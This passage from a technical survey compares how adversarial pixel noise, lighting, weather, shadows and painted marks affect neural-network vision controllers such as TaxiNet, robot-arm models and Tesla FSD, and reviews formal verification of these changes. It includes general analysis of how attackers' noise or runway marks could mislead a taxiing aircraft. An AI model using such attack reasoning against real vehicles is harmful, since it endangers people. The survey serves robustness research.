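- A mark that crosses the line and covers 4 of its 16 pixels lets 4 asphalt pixels take their place, and the value falls from 0.9 to 0.775.
- A mark that runs along the line and hides all the paint lowers the value to 0.4, the same as bare asphalt.

A wider line gives some protection. If it fills 48 pixels of the box, a mark can cover 32 of them without changing the value.

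### Errors that last

Low sun stays in view for a whole run, and the reading errors it causes may point the same way in image after image. Suppose the network's position reading is always wrong by b metres and its heading reading by c degrees. The steering law that Katz and colleagues use becomes

φ = −0.74(p + b) − 0.44(θ + c)

which is the same as

φ = −0.74(p + b + 0.59c) − 0.44θ

because 0.44/0.74 is 0.59. The aircraft steers exactly as it would with perfect readings and a centreline in a different place. It comes to rest on that imaginary line, where θ and φ are both zero:

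p = −b − 0.59c

Each degree of constant heading error moves the resting point by 0.59 m. A heading error of about 2.5° is enough to exceed Boeing's 1.5 m limit for TaxiNet, even if the position reading is perfect. Position and heading errors can also cancel. An aircraft whose position reading is off by 3 m and whose heading reading is off by −5° settles within a few centimetres of the true line, although a test of individual images would show two substantial errors.

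If the errors are instead random and independent from one image to the next, they partly average out. Under the equations of motion for small angles, the spread in the aircraft's actual position is 0.28 times the spread in the position reading. The table shows the effect of a 5 m error on an aircraft that starts on the centreline and has no other errors in its state readings.

| Error in the position reading | Effect on the aircraft |
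|---|---|
| 5 m in one image | drifts about 0.6 m, then returns |
| 5 m in six images running | drifts about 3 m, then returns |
| 5 m in every image, same direction | settles 5 m from the line |
| Random in every image, standard deviation 5 m | wanders, standard deviation 1.4 m |

The six-image case might correspond to a puddle that first misleads the network from 30 m away, at a taxiing speed of 5 m/s.

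Adversarial noise can be coordinated across images. At δ = 0.040, the noise search succeeded by pushing left in every image, so bounding each image separately allows lasting errors. It also allows sequences that no scene could produce. A real puddle grows and moves steadily through the view as the aircraft approaches, but a set of permitted changes that applies to each image separately also includes a puddle that jumps from side to side every second. A verifier that treats the images separately has to cover the jumping puddle too, so it may fail to prove that a controller is safe even if the controller can handle every real puddle.

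### The case for noise bounds

Noise bounds are still useful. Someone who has broken into the link between camera and network can change every pixel, and will choose the worst pattern rather than a typical one. A bound also covers small errors in the camera itself, whatever their cause. An engineer needs only an image and a number to state a bound, and doesn't have to model runways, water or light.

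*Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (Mangal, Leino and colleagues, 2023) gives the fullest defence. Here ℓp means the family of distances that includes the three in the puddle table, and certifying means proving local robustness. Mangal and colleagues regard resistance to pixel noise as a minimum requirement for security-critical uses, and argue that the methods also work for other changes. For example, a verifier can bound an image's angle of rotation in the same way as it bounds a pixel's value, even though the rotated images do not form a noise box.

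Their strongest argument is that nobody can give a verifier a general definition of when two images show the same thing, which is the same difficulty as defining "every image of a wet runway at sunset". A second network could compare the images, but an attacker might fool both networks at once, and a certificate based on the second network's output would be unsound.

This is true of similarity in general, but a verifier can work with stated ranges for a puddle's position, size and brightness. However, someone has to list the changes to consider, and the proof doesn't cover any that are missing from the list.

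Proofs also end the cycle in which researchers publish a defence against known attacks and others soon break it with a new one. A certificate holds against every attack within the bound, including those that nobody has invented. Mangal and colleagues express this as a theorem for classifiers, which are networks that sort inputs into categories. The share of inputs that a network classifies correctly and with a certificate is a lower bound on its accuracy under any attack within the bound. The theorem assumes that inputs with different correct answers lie at least twice the noise bound apart. The two runway images with the line in different places are only 0.5 apart, so the assumption would fail for any bound above 0.25, including the 0.477 needed to cover the puddle.

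Certificates now take little computation for some networks. A Lipschitz constant is a limit on how fast a function's output can change as its input changes. If a designer builds a network with a known constant, a certificate takes no more computation than running the network once, as the tutorial *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) explains. *LipNeXt* (2026) extends the approach to networks with billions of parameters.

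In principle, a Lipschitz constant also limits the effect of a puddle, but that limit can be too loose to be useful. If a hypothetical taxiing network's position reading can change by at most 10 m per unit of Euclidean distance between images, noise at δ = 0.028 can shift the reading by at most 3.2 m, which is a useful guarantee. The limit for the puddle would be 12 m, which is more than the distance from the centreline to the runway's edge.

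Mangal and colleagues acknowledge a common objection that noise bounds make the modeled attacker both too weak and too strong. A real attacker can make changes larger than the bounds allow, such as painting asphalt so that its pixel values rise from 0.4 to 0.9. But the bounds also assume that the attacker controls every pixel, which someone with a bucket of paint does not.

*Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025) raises a different problem. A certificate gives a distance within which the network's answer stays the same, but that answer may be wrong. The paper's example is a classifier that gives the same answer to every input and so can be certified everywhere. The equivalent taxiing network would always report 0 m and 0°. Noise could not change its output, but an aircraft that started on the line and 5° off course would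 leave the runway after 23 seconds.

During testing, the tester knows the correct answers and can easily guard against this by counting only the images that the network gets right. In service, nobody knows the correct answer, and the image may already contain an attacker's changes when the network receives it. A certificate then guarantees that an attack within the bound has not changed the answer, but not that the answer is correct or that the attacker stayed within the bound.

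Cullen and colleagues add that proofs based on one measure of distance can miss attacks that are small by another, and that the usual bounds are unlikely to cover rotations and shifts of the image. They warn of "security theater", in which users take a narrow guarantee for a general one and neglect other precautions. They answer the objection that any improvement helps by arguing that the false confidence may outweigh it. They don't measure how users respond, so this part of the argument is a prediction.

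The two papers disagree more about the practical value of the mathematics than about the mathematics itself. A proof about noise is good evidence that a controller can withstand small sensor errors and a tampered video link, but neither paper gives a reason to treat it as evidence about how the controller will behave on a wet runway.

### Does resistance to noise carry over to weather?

A network trained to withstand noise might still cope better with rain or fog. Mangal and colleagues cite findings that resistance to noise can improve resistance to other changes. The usual way to build resistance to noise is adversarial training, which repeatedly finds noise that misleads the network and trains it on the noisy images.

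In *From Snow to Rain*, Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues (2026) tested this on small images of traffic signs in 14 classes. They trained one network on clear images only and another on both clear images and images with adversarial noise of up to 8/255. In the heaviest rain, the first network classified 57.9% of the signs correctly and the noise-trained one 54.0%.

They also trained networks on images from a generator that had learned to add rain to clear pictures. Accuracy in the heaviest rain rose to 62.8% when they searched for the generated rain that misled the network most, and to 70.2% when the generator produced only milder rain. In the heaviest snow, networks trained with a snow generator reached about 76%, while the plain and noise-trained networks both fell below 70%. The comparison favours the generators because each had learned the kind of weather in the test, but it does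 show that noise training was no substitute for weather in the training images.

The thesis *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) used learned generators on the same collection of signs and extended the tests to shadow and haze. The gains over ordinary training grew as the conditions became harder, though they were modest in rain.

The kind of change makes a large difference. *Robust-LLaVA* (Malik, Shamshad and colleagues, 2025) compared photo-captioning systems that use different networks to process the image. One used CLIP, a widely used network that learned to match images with text. Another used a version of CLIP with brief adversarial training, and a third used a network adversarially trained on a very large scale. The table gives the percentage by which each system's caption score fell between the mildest and most severe levels of each change.

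| Change to the image | Plain CLIP | CLIP with brief noise training | Large-scale noise training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random (Gaussian) noise | 33.9 | 55.7 | 27.9 |
| JPEG compression | 10.7 | 7.7 | 2.2 |
| Brightness | 3.9 | 19.9 | 7.2 |
| Snow | 13.6 | 50.2 | 25.4 |
| Fog | 14.5 | 84.3 | 56.7 |
| Contrast | 31.2 | 94.0 | 95.7 |

Large-scale noise training helped with random noise and compression, which make small, fine-grained changes across the image. But the resulting model did far worse than plain CLIP with fog and reduced contrast. A network that has learned to ignore faint differences between pixels may also ignore an object that fog has made faint, though the experiment does not test this.

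In *Beyond Standard Benchmarks*, Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues (2026) examined 22 image-and-text models and found a similar pattern outside weather. The noise-trained versions of CLIP were less accurate than standard CLIP on unaltered photographs that image classifiers often get wrong, and on objects with misleading labels stuck to them.

*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) had already reported this weakness in fog and low contrast. Adversarial training improved average accuracy over a standard set of image corruptions, but under the most severe loss of contrast, accuracy was 55%, compared with 85% for the ordinary network. An average over many corruptions can therefore hide a serious loss of accuracy under low contrast, which is the corruption that matters on a foggy runway. These experiments all involve naming or describing what is in a picture,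 and none measures how a vehicle steers.

Bad weather can also weaken the protection against noise. *Certified Adversarial Defenses Meet Out-of-Distribution Corruptions* (2021) measured the average size of noise that a classifier could provably withstand. That size was up to 54% smaller on images altered by changes such as fog, frost, snow, brightness and contrast than on clean images. If the taxiing network behaves the same way, a noise level proved harmless on images of a clear day may be enough to mislead it in fog.

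## How badly do lighting, weather and surface markings affect controllers?

A network that misclassifies more images in fog might still steer well enough to keep an aircraft on the runway, so testing the controller requires running the closed loop in poor light and bad weather. Fremont, Chiu and colleagues tested Boeing's experimental TaxiNet this way in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*. They connected it to the X-Plane simulator and to VerifAI, a toolkit that picks the conditions for each run and records how close the system comes to violating its requirement.

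### TaxiNet from 6 am to 6 pm

VerifAI varied six quantities: the aircraft's heading, its starting position along and across the runway, the time of day, the type of cloud and the amount of rain. The six cloud types ranged from clear to stormy, and about a third of the runs had rain. The aircraft started anywhere along 2,000 m of runway, up to 8 m from the centreline and up to 30° off course, and taxied for 30 seconds.

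A run that starts 8 m from the centreline immediately breaks Boeing's 1.5 m limit, so the researchers relaxed the rule to give the aircraft ten seconds to come within 1.5 m, after which it had to stay there. TaxiNet broke the relaxed rule in 45% of more than 4,000 randomly chosen runs, and the aircraft left the runway in 9.1%.

All of these failures came from the network's errors in estimating the aircraft's position and heading from images. When Fremont and colleagues repeated the failed runs with the true values, the aircraft met the requirement every time.

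Dim light explains many of the failures. TaxiNet met the requirement in almost all late-morning runs but consistently failed in the early morning. Other failures stem from an intersection about 1,450 m down the runway, where the crossing runway hides both the centreline and the edge lines. Aircraft that started near this point typically veered off altogether, exceeding the 1.5 m limit by about 30 m.

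Between 2 and 3 pm on cloudless days, TaxiNet did worse than it did under dark cloud, even though the runway was bright and easy to see. Brightness alone could not be the reason, because TaxiNet did very well at noon. The aircraft's own shadow enters the camera's view shortly after noon and moves across it during the afternoon, and clouds make the shadow much fainter. When a cloudless scenario was rerun with shadows switched off in the simulator, the afternoon fluctuations disappeared.

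Only the shadows differed between the two sets of runs, so this is good evidence that they were the cause. It also shows how an ordinary scene can produce the lasting errors described earlier. The shadow moves with the aircraft, so it covers much the same part of every image in a 30-second run.

### What retraining changed

Fremont and colleagues then retrained the network on new images from the same range of conditions. They kept the number of images the same, so any improvement had to come from the choice of images.

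| Training images | Met the relaxed requirement | Left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Original set | 55% | 9.1% |
| Random conditions | 82% | 3.9% |
| Evenly spread conditions | 83% | 0.6% |
| Extra images of the intersection and the start of the runway | 86% | 0.5% |

The networks trained on random and evenly spread conditions performed about equally well at all hours, and the problems with early light and afternoon shadows went away. The intersection remained difficult. Half of the training images for the last network in the table came from the 400 m around the intersection. With that network, the aircraft rarely left the runway there, but it still strayed several metres from the line and steered worse on the rest of the runway.

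Adding examples of a failure to the training set can make a controller worse overall. The network trained on random conditions met the requirement in 82% of runs. After further training on a set enlarged by a fifth, it met the requirement in 85% of runs if the extra images showed ordinary conditions, but only 73% if they all showed the intersection.

Even the best network failed in 14% of runs. The researchers call this clearly inadequate for a safety-critical system, but add that TaxiNet is a prototype that Boeing never meant to deploy. The retrained networks were tested on the same runway and in the same range of conditions as in training, so they may score lower at another airport.

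### 400 runs without a failure

The smaller taxiing network looks far better on paper, with no failures in the 400 ordinary simulations by Julian and colleagues. However, the two tests covered very different conditions:

| | TaxiNet | Small taxiing network |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | more than 4,000 | 400 |
| Time of day | 6 am to 6 pm | 9 am to 3 pm |
| Weather | six cloud types, with and without rain | four cloud conditions |
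| Starting position | up to 8 m from the line | up to 5 m from the line |
| Starting heading | up to 30° off course | up to 20° off course |

If 400 independent runs produce no failure, the failure rate under those conditions is below about 0.75%, with 95% confidence. That bound is useful for cloudy or clear days between 9 am and 3 pm, but it doesn't cover the early morning, when TaxiNet did worst. Neither study ran both networks, so the figures do not show which one is more robust to weather.

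Of the two networks, only the small one has results for both weather and adversarial noise. The four cloud conditions caused no failures, while noise of 0.028 drove the aircraft off the runway. These results don't show that noise is the greater danger, because the cloud tests used randomly sampled mild conditions, while the noise tests used the worst pattern found for each image. A fair comparison would require an equally thorough search for the worst puddle, shadow or hour of the day.

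### Which errors matter to a controller

Some changes that fool a vision network don't affect the vehicle. The braking car from the introduction, travelling at 20 m/s, needs about 25 m to stop under full braking. If it is 50 m from the obstacle and the network reads 55 m in one frame, the car has 25 m to spare and plenty of time to correct the mistake. At 28 m, it has less than 3 m to spare, and the same 5 m error could cause a crash if it delays full braking by more than a few frames. A test that scores only the distance readings would count the two errors as equal.

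Agarwal and Chinchali (2022), in *Synthesizing Adversarial Visual Scenarios for Model-Based Robotic Control*, used this difference to choose training images. Standard training adds images with random changes of contrast, brightness or blur, many of which hardly affect control. Their method looks instead for changes in the scene that make the vehicle's task more costly:

1. An image generator draws a scene from a list of numbers ν.
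2. The vision network and a planner turn the image into waypoints, the points that the vehicle should pass through.
3. A conventional controller works out how to follow the waypoints, and a cost J adds up the deviations from the desired path and the control effort.
4. A search changes ν to a nearby ν̄ that gives a higher cost.

The search minimises

−J(ν̄) + κ‖ν − ν̄‖²

The first term favours a high cost, and the second keeps the new scene close to the original, so a larger κ gives milder changes. Because every step from ν to J is differentiable, the search can calculate which change in the scene raises the cost fastest. In the taxiing task, the search blurred the centreline in a way that resembles fog. The aircraft's true position is the same in the blurred image, so the original label is still correct and the image can be added to the training set without relabelling.

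Agarwal and Chinchali trained taxiing networks on morning and afternoon images and tested them on night images. Training with the chosen scenes reduced the control cost by 36.2% compared with standard random changes. The reduction on unfamiliar scenes was 33.6% in a simple planning task and 29.1% for a simulated robot arm. However, the method did slightly worse than standard training on familiar scenes.

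At night, the error in the waypoints fell by 89.2%, far more than the control cost did. Part of the gap arises because steering takes some effort even with perfect waypoints, so the control cost cannot fall to zero. But the gap also shows that a large improvement in vision can overstate the benefit to control.

The night result has two limits. The image generator was trained on night images, although the vision network was not, so the method had some help with night conditions. The 36.2% figure also comes from individual test images, not from an aircraft taxiing through a whole night run, so it cannot be compared with TaxiNet's failure rates.

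### Lighting and noise on the same robot arm

Several recent tests measure the effects of both lighting and noise on the same controller. Most use vision-language-action models, which are networks guided by images and a written instruction. Wu and colleagues attacked this type of network with a patch.

In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested ten versions of such models on simulated tabletop tasks, changing one aspect of the scene or image at a time. The table gives the percentage of tasks each model completed.

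| Model | No change | Lighting | Background textures | Noise and blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 4.4 | 25.3 | 19.3 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 85.8 | 92.4 | 76.7 |
| OpenVLA-OFT without wrist camera | 95.3 | 68.2 | 92.5 | 51.4 |
| OpenVLA-OFT trained on all task sets | 97.6 | 91.6 | 83.6 | 76.3 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 79.6 | 78.5 | 79.4 |
| π0-fast | 85.5 | 73.0 | 67.7 | 75.8 |
| Nora | 87.9 | 31.0 | 50.5 | 17.6 |
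| WorldVLA | 79.1 | 29.4 | 14.5 | 12.2 |
| UniVLA | 95.2 | 59.1 | 80.0 | 25.3 |
| RIPT-VLA | 97.5 | 87.9 | 90.4 | 73.8 |
| Average | 90.6 | 61.0 | 67.5 | 50.8 |

Noise and blur reduced performance more than lighting did for eight of the ten models, though the difference was tiny for π0. Moving the camera was worse than either and lowered the average to 28.5%.

The noise in this test is random, so the results show how poor image quality affects the models, not how adversarial noise does. The ranking also depends on how strong Fei and colleagues made each change, because there is no common scale for comparing the severity of a new lamp and a blurred image.

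A second camera on the arm's wrist made a large difference. Without it, OpenVLA-OFT's success fell from 85.8% to 68.2% under changed lighting. When Fei and colleagues blacked out the main camera's image and kept the wrist view, three models still completed between 43% and 67% of their tasks. They explain that lighting changes affect the wrist camera's view less because it is close to the object. A second wing camera on the taxiing aircraft would not have this advantage, because it would view the same runway from a similar distance, although the aircraft's shadow might fall on only one side.

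Newer models handle changed lighting better than older ones, but their handling of noise has not improved as much. *MambaAct* (2026) reports 95.2% success under changed lighting and 73.5% under noise on the same benchmark. A high score in normal conditions is also a poor predictor of performance when conditions change. *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026) compared six models. Xiaomi-Robotics-0 scored highest on unaltered tasks but averaged 73.9% when the scene, camera, robot or image changed. OpenPI had the highest average under those changes, 85.3%, although several models had beaten it on the unaltered tasks.

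### Which kinds of bad image stop a real arm

Fang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Centric Observation Adaptation for Robust Visual Control under Dynamic Perturbations*, measured the effects of noise and blur separately. They used the vision-language-action model π0.5 to control a real robot arm with a fixed camera and a wrist camera. Before moving the arm, they altered recorded camera images in seven ways and measured how far the model's predicted joint movements differed from a human demonstration.

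Rain, snow, haze, random noise and heavy image compression changed this error by at most 8%, even at full strength. Motion blur at full strength raised it by 134%, and severe low light raised it by 117%. The random noise had a standard deviation of 25 brightness steps out of 255, or about 0.1 on a 0-to-1 scale. That is more than three times the size of the adversarial noise that drove the simulated aircraft off the runway. The two systems are too different to compare directly, but tolerating strong random noise is no evidence that a controller can resist adversarial noise.

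This suggests that blur may cause much of the damage shown in the combined noise and blur column of the earlier table, though the models and tasks differ.

Fang and colleagues then let the arm work with the altered images, on two tasks with 20 attempts each:

| Condition | Cube into a box | Cup onto a coaster |
|---|---|---|
| Normal images | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Motion blur | 1 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
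| Dimmed room with added noise | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

The blur was strong, smearing each point over about 45 pixels by the published formula, a fifth of the image's width. In the dimmed room, the researchers also added random noise to the camera images, so the zeros do not measure the effect of darkness alone.

The robot arm coped much better with digitally darkened images than with a darkened room. Under simulated low light at 90% of full strength, which cuts brightness to 28% and adds noise, the arm succeeded in at least eight of ten attempts. Fang and colleagues don't report how dark the real room was, so it may have been darker than the simulation. Still, testing only with simulated low light would have missed the failures in the real room.

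The results for rain and haze need similar caution. The rain is semi-transparent streaks drawn over the image, with no wet surfaces or reflections. The haze is thickest at the bottom of the image, whereas fog on a runway mostly hides distant things, which appear higher up. An arm's tolerance of these overlays may be weak evidence of how an aircraft would perform in real rain or fog.

The effect of altering the image depends as much on the task as on the alteration. In simulation, Fang and colleagues tested controllers for eight tasks while the image switched at random among the seven alterations. The score of a controller for a running, cheetah-like robot fell from 749 to 13, while a controller for a walking robot lost only 6% of its score. An average over tasks would not show this difference.

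Fang and colleagues also trained a separate network to repair each image before it reached the controller. On the real arm, this raised the number of successes from 3 to 35 out of 40 attempts under blur, and from 0 to 33 in the dimmed room. They trained the repair network on computer-generated versions of the same kinds of damage, so it might work less well on unfamiliar kinds. In simulation, the controller with repaired images kept between 70% and 97% of its normal score under six kinds of damage that were absent from the repair network's training.

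Other tests on robot arms do not cleanly compare pixel noise with semantic change. *RobustVLA* (2025) tested image noise and a neon lamp on a real robot, but it introduced the lamp together with unrelated objects, so the lamp's own effect is unclear. *CLAP* (2026) changed the lighting, the tablecloth and the objects, and its three models completed between 16.7% and 70.0% of the tasks on average. It did not test noise, so its results cannot be used to rank the two threats.

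### Marks placed on purpose

A mark an attacker paints on a runway is also a semantic perturbation, but the attacker can choose its shape and position to do the most harm, just as a noise search chooses changes to pixels.

In the TaxiNet study, Fremont and colleagues originally added a tyre mark to the simulated runway and varied its position and appearance. The effect was negligible, and they dropped the mark to keep the experiment simple. This is some evidence that ordinary marks do little harm, but it does not extend to marks designed to mislead the network. In the robot-arm experiment by Wu and colleagues, a patch of chosen pixels did far more damage than a random one, although neither was a physical mark.

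An attacker's mark on the ground stops working once the vehicle has driven past it. If the mark misleads the taxiing network in six successive images, like the puddle considered earlier, a 5 m reading error makes the aircraft drift about 3 m. By the same arithmetic, an error of about 2.5 m would break Boeing's 1.5 m limit, but pushing the aircraft off the runway would take an error of about 17 m. A single mark is therefore much more likely to cause a swerve than a departure from the runway. Several marks in a row could prolong the error, and someone who controls the video link can disturb every image.

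### Cars in glare, fog and dust

Some of the most detailed official findings on vehicles on public roads concern Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver-assistance system that relies on cameras alone. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports the results of a 17-month preliminary investigation by NHTSA, the US road safety regulator. It lists nine crashes, one fatal, in conditions such as sun glare or airborne dust and mist.

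FSD includes software meant to detect when the cameras can no longer see well and to warn the driver. In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, this software either failed to detect the problem or gave no warning until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers also revealed further crashes in similar conditions, in each of which FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

The cameras therefore lost sight of something important, and the car also failed to hand over to the driver in time. The taxiing networks in the simulator studies have no such fallback, so their failure rates measure only the effect of the misread images.

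Tesla has since updated the warning software. The update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes, according to Tesla's own analysis. Tesla has also announced a new way of processing camera data that it says removes the problem of glare. NHTSA did not know which cars had this feature when it published its findings in March 2026.

The nine crashes don't give a failure rate because NHTSA does not report how far cars drove with FSD in glare or fog. The count may also be too low, since gaps in Tesla's data made it hard to identify all the relevant crashes. The findings include no measurements of pixel noise, so they cannot show whether noise or poor visibility is more dangerous for these cars.

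NHTSA has moved its FSD case to an engineering analysis, the step that usually comes before a recall, according to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*. The analysis covers about 3.2 million vehicles. NHTSA has not yet concluded that FSD is defective.

In July 2026, NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) asked Tesla for the maximum distance at which its system can detect and classify objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare. For conditions that vary in severity, it also asked for measurements such as fog density. The request defines reduced visibility as a condition the car cannot clear, and notes that wipers and headlights may deal with ordinary rain and darkness. Engineers could use these detection distances, but not a list of crashes, to work out how fast a car can safely drive in a given fog.

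## Can lighting and viewpoint changes be written down as formulas?

Each TaxiNet run tested one hour of the day and one kind of weather. To prove something about a whole range of conditions, a verifier needs an exact description of every possible image in that range. For some changes, such as dimmer light or a tilted camera, a short formula gives this description by computing the new image from the old one and a few numbers.

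### Two numbers instead of four pixels

The simplest formula changes brightness and contrast:

x′ = ax + b

A uniform lighting change can be written as ax + b, where the contrast factor a and brightness shift b are the same for every pixel value x. An even haze also fits this formula, since mixing 30% white into every pixel means a = 0.7 and b = 0.3.

Take an image of four pixels, in which the second shows a painted line and the fourth a pale patch of asphalt. A toy network subtracts the fourth pixel from the second, and a positive result means that the line is at the second pixel. If a can range from 0.8 to 1.2 and b from −0.1 to 0.1, each pixel on its own has these limits:

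| Pixel | Original value | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (asphalt) | 0.3 | 0.14 | 0.46 |
| 2 (line) | 0.7 | 0.46 | 0.94 |
| 3 (asphalt) | 0.3 | 0.14 | 0.46 |
| 4 (pale patch) | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.70 |

These intervals allow the line to be as dark as 0.46 while the patch is as bright as 0.70. The difference would then be −0.24, and the network would mistake the patch for the line. But this would require a and b to be at their lowest for the line and at their highest for the patch, and both pixels share the same a and b. The formula gives a difference of (0.7a + b) − (0.5a + b) = 0.2a, which always lies between 0.16 and 0.24, so the network is right every time.

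An engineer can keep the link between the pixels by putting the formula in front of the network as an extra layer. This layer takes a and b as inputs and passes the four pixels 0.3a + b, 0.7a + b, 0.3a + b and 0.5a + b to the original network, which is unchanged. The combined network has two inputs, each with its own range, so existing tools for pixel noise can analyze it.

The extra layer is not enough by itself. Henriksen and Lomuscio (2023), in *Robust Training of Neural Networks against Bias Field Perturbations*, prove that it does not help the crudest kind of analysis when the brightness changes. That analysis passes only each unit's lowest and highest values from layer to layer, so in the toy example it would compute the table above and lose the link immediately. A better verifier carries the bounds as formulas in a and b, so b cancels in the subtraction.

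A camera also can't deliver values below 0 or above 1. Mohapatra, Weng and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against A Family of Semantic Perturbations*, build this limit into the layer with two ReLUs per pixel:

x′ = ReLU(ax + b) − ReLU(ax + b − 1)

If ax + b is 1.2, for example, the layer returns 1.2 − 0.2 = 1.

The formula is even simpler for the small taxiing network. Changing brightness and contrast evenly doesn't affect which 16 pixels in each box are brightest, and re-centring cancels b, so only a remains. As long as no pixel reaches the end of its scale, all the versions of one runway image lie on a straight line. A ReLU network's output along such a line is piecewise linear, and with only 32 ReLUs, a program could compute every piece exactly.

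### An Airbus classifier

Elboher, Elsaleh and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing*, used such layers on a prototype network from Airbus. The network has about 8,000 ReLUs and classifies 32 × 32 images taken from a taxiing aircraft as aircraft, vehicle, person or no object. They used Marabou to check whether each change could alter the network's answer for images it had classified correctly.

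| Change | Proved harmless | Counterexample found | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness, up to 0.1 | 97.8% | 2.2% | 0% |
| Brightness, up to 0.5 | 87.3% | 12.7% | 0% |
| Contrast, up to 10% | 96.3% | 3.7% | 0% |
| Contrast, up to 50% | 73.3% | 26.7% | 0% |
| Noise, up to 0.05 | 21.4% | 29.6% | 49.0% |
| Noise, up to 0.1 | 1.3% | 75.6% | 23.2% |

Elboher and colleagues conclude that the classifier is much more vulnerable to noise than to brightness changes. Noise of a given size should fool it on at least as many images as a brightness change of the same size, because raising every pixel by 0.1 is one of the patterns that noise of 0.1 can take. Stronger evidence for their conclusion is that noise of 0.05 fooled the classifier on more images than a brightness change ten times as large.

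The result for the largest brightness change calls for some caution because the formula in this experiment does not clip pixel values, so a pixel of 0.7 can rise to 1.2. The proofs therefore include values that no camera produces. An overexposed camera would produce a washed-out image instead, which the proofs do not cover.

Marabou can analyze brightness and noise together, since both are added to pixel values. Contrast is harder to combine with noise because it multiplies one unknown by another, and most verifiers only handle linear operations.

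### Testing every possible image

In *Towards Practical Verification of Machine Learning*, Pei, Zhu and colleagues (2017) present a tool called VeriVis. It computes which different images a transformation can produce and runs the network on each one, without analyzing the network itself. The number of images is limited because a pixel in an ordinary digital image has only 256 possible values, so many values of the parameter *a* give exactly the same image after rounding.

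Changing the contrast produces a manageable number of different images. As a rises from 0.8 to 1.2, a pixel at brightness 100 moves from 80 to 120, changing 40 times. Adding up the changes for all 255 non-zero brightness levels gives at most about 13,000 different images, however many pixels the photograph has.

VeriVis works without access to the network's weights, and it would cover the taxiing network's image preparation without extra work. Pei and colleagues checked 12 properties on 15 systems, including four steering networks and five commercial image-recognition services. For steering, the angle had to stay within a set tolerance of the angle for the unaltered image. On average, VeriVis verified the properties for 31.7% of the test images. It also found up to 64.8 times as many violations as gradient-based searches.

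The number of images multiplies when several things change at once. Combining the contrast range with 50 brightness shifts could produce 650,000 images for each photograph. The method also depends on rounding pixel values. Mohapatra and colleagues treat pixels as real numbers, so a network that passes at rotations of 30° and 30.00009° might still fail at an angle in between. The only changes for which they test every case are whole-pixel shifts and square patches that hide part of the image.

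### Colour, rotation and curved sets of images

Mohapatra and colleagues write other changes as layers in front of the network. The table shows results for a network that recognises traffic signs. The first three columns of figures give the average change that a verifier could prove harmless. The last gives the change at which a search over a fine grid of values made the network choose a particular wrong sign. Hue runs from 0 to 6 around the colour wheel, and the other two scales run from 0 to 1.

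| Change | Separate interval for each pixel | Extra layer | Extra layer, range split into parts | Search succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hue | 0.091 | 0.771 | 2.310 | 2.388 |
| Saturation | 0.020 | 0.380 | 0.435 | 0.444 |
| Lightness | 0.005 | 0.134 | 0.332 | 0.365 |

For changes in lightness, keeping the link between the pixels makes the provable range 27 times as wide. Splitting the range and checking the parts separately extends it close to the point where the network fails.

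Splitting matters most for rotation. Many verifiers compute linear bounds on a network's outputs, and Mohapatra and colleagues show that when such a verifier certifies several images in one pass, it also certifies every average of them. This does no harm for brightness and contrast, because the average of two possible images is also possible unless pixels are clipped. But the average of two views of a runway from different angles shows two faint centrelines. So a verifier can't certify a wide range of angles in one pass if the network's output is wrong for some of the averages.

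In a single pass, the verifier could prove the traffic-sign network safe for rotations of only 0.04° on average. Mohapatra and colleagues then divided the range into half-degree intervals, each with 100 subdivisions that share most of the computation. This raised the provable rotation to 31.5°, compared with 33.4° for the search. On a network for small photographs, the gap stayed wide, with 14.8° proved and 37.5° for the search.

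### Light that varies across the image

Low sun may light one side of a runway more than the other, so a single a and b for the whole image won't do. A bias field multiplies each pixel by a factor that changes smoothly with its position. If i and j run from 0 to 1 across and down the image, the factor is the sum of 16 terms

aₜᵍ · iᵗ · jᵍ, with t and g each from 0 to 3

where the 16 coefficients aₜᵍ are the inputs to the new first layer. The term with t = g = 0 is the same everywhere, and the others tilt and bend the lighting.

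The method can handle large networks because the verifier works with 16 numbers instead of thousands of pixels. *Bias Field Robustness Verification of Large Neural Image Classifiers* (2021) reports analyses of networks with up to 6.5 million ReLUs. *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (2022) included bias fields among its problems, with a limit of 0.06. The constant term could then vary between 0.94 and 1.06, and each of the other 15 by 0.004 either way. Even in the corner where all the terms add up, the factor stays between 0.88 and 1.12. These proofs would not cover the earlier hangar shadow, which cut brightness by half and had a sharp edge.

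Henriksen and Lomuscio also used bias fields in training, rewarding a network when the computed bounds showed that no permitted field could change its prediction. Under the widest fields they tried, they could certify none of the test photographs for an ordinarily trained network. Training with plain intervals raised the certified share to 35.2% but lowered ordinary accuracy from 82.9% to 46.3%. Training with bounds that keep track of the coefficients raised the certified share to 62.9% and lowered ordinary accuracy only to 76.6%.

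### Moving the camera

When a camera photographs a flat surface from two places, a formula called a homography gives the point in the first image that corresponds to each point in the second. Durand and colleagues derive it from the camera's position and three angles. If the camera turns sideways by an angle ψ, the pixel in column u of the new image takes its value from column

u₀ = c + f · (f sin ψ + (u − c) cos ψ) / (f cos ψ − (u − c) sin ψ)

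of the old one, where c is the centre column and f is the focal length in pixels. With f = 300, a turn of 1° shifts the source of the centre pixel by 5.2 columns, and that of a pixel 150 columns to the right by 6.6. The row changes too. Shifting or rotating the flat image can't reproduce this uneven stretching.

As the camera turns, a single pixel may go from black to white to grey as the edge of a sign passes over it. A verifier needs straight lines that stay below and above this curve. Durand and colleagues extend an earlier method for flat rotations, which finds a lower line as follows:

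1. Divide the range of angles into parts and compute the pixel's value at sample angles in each.
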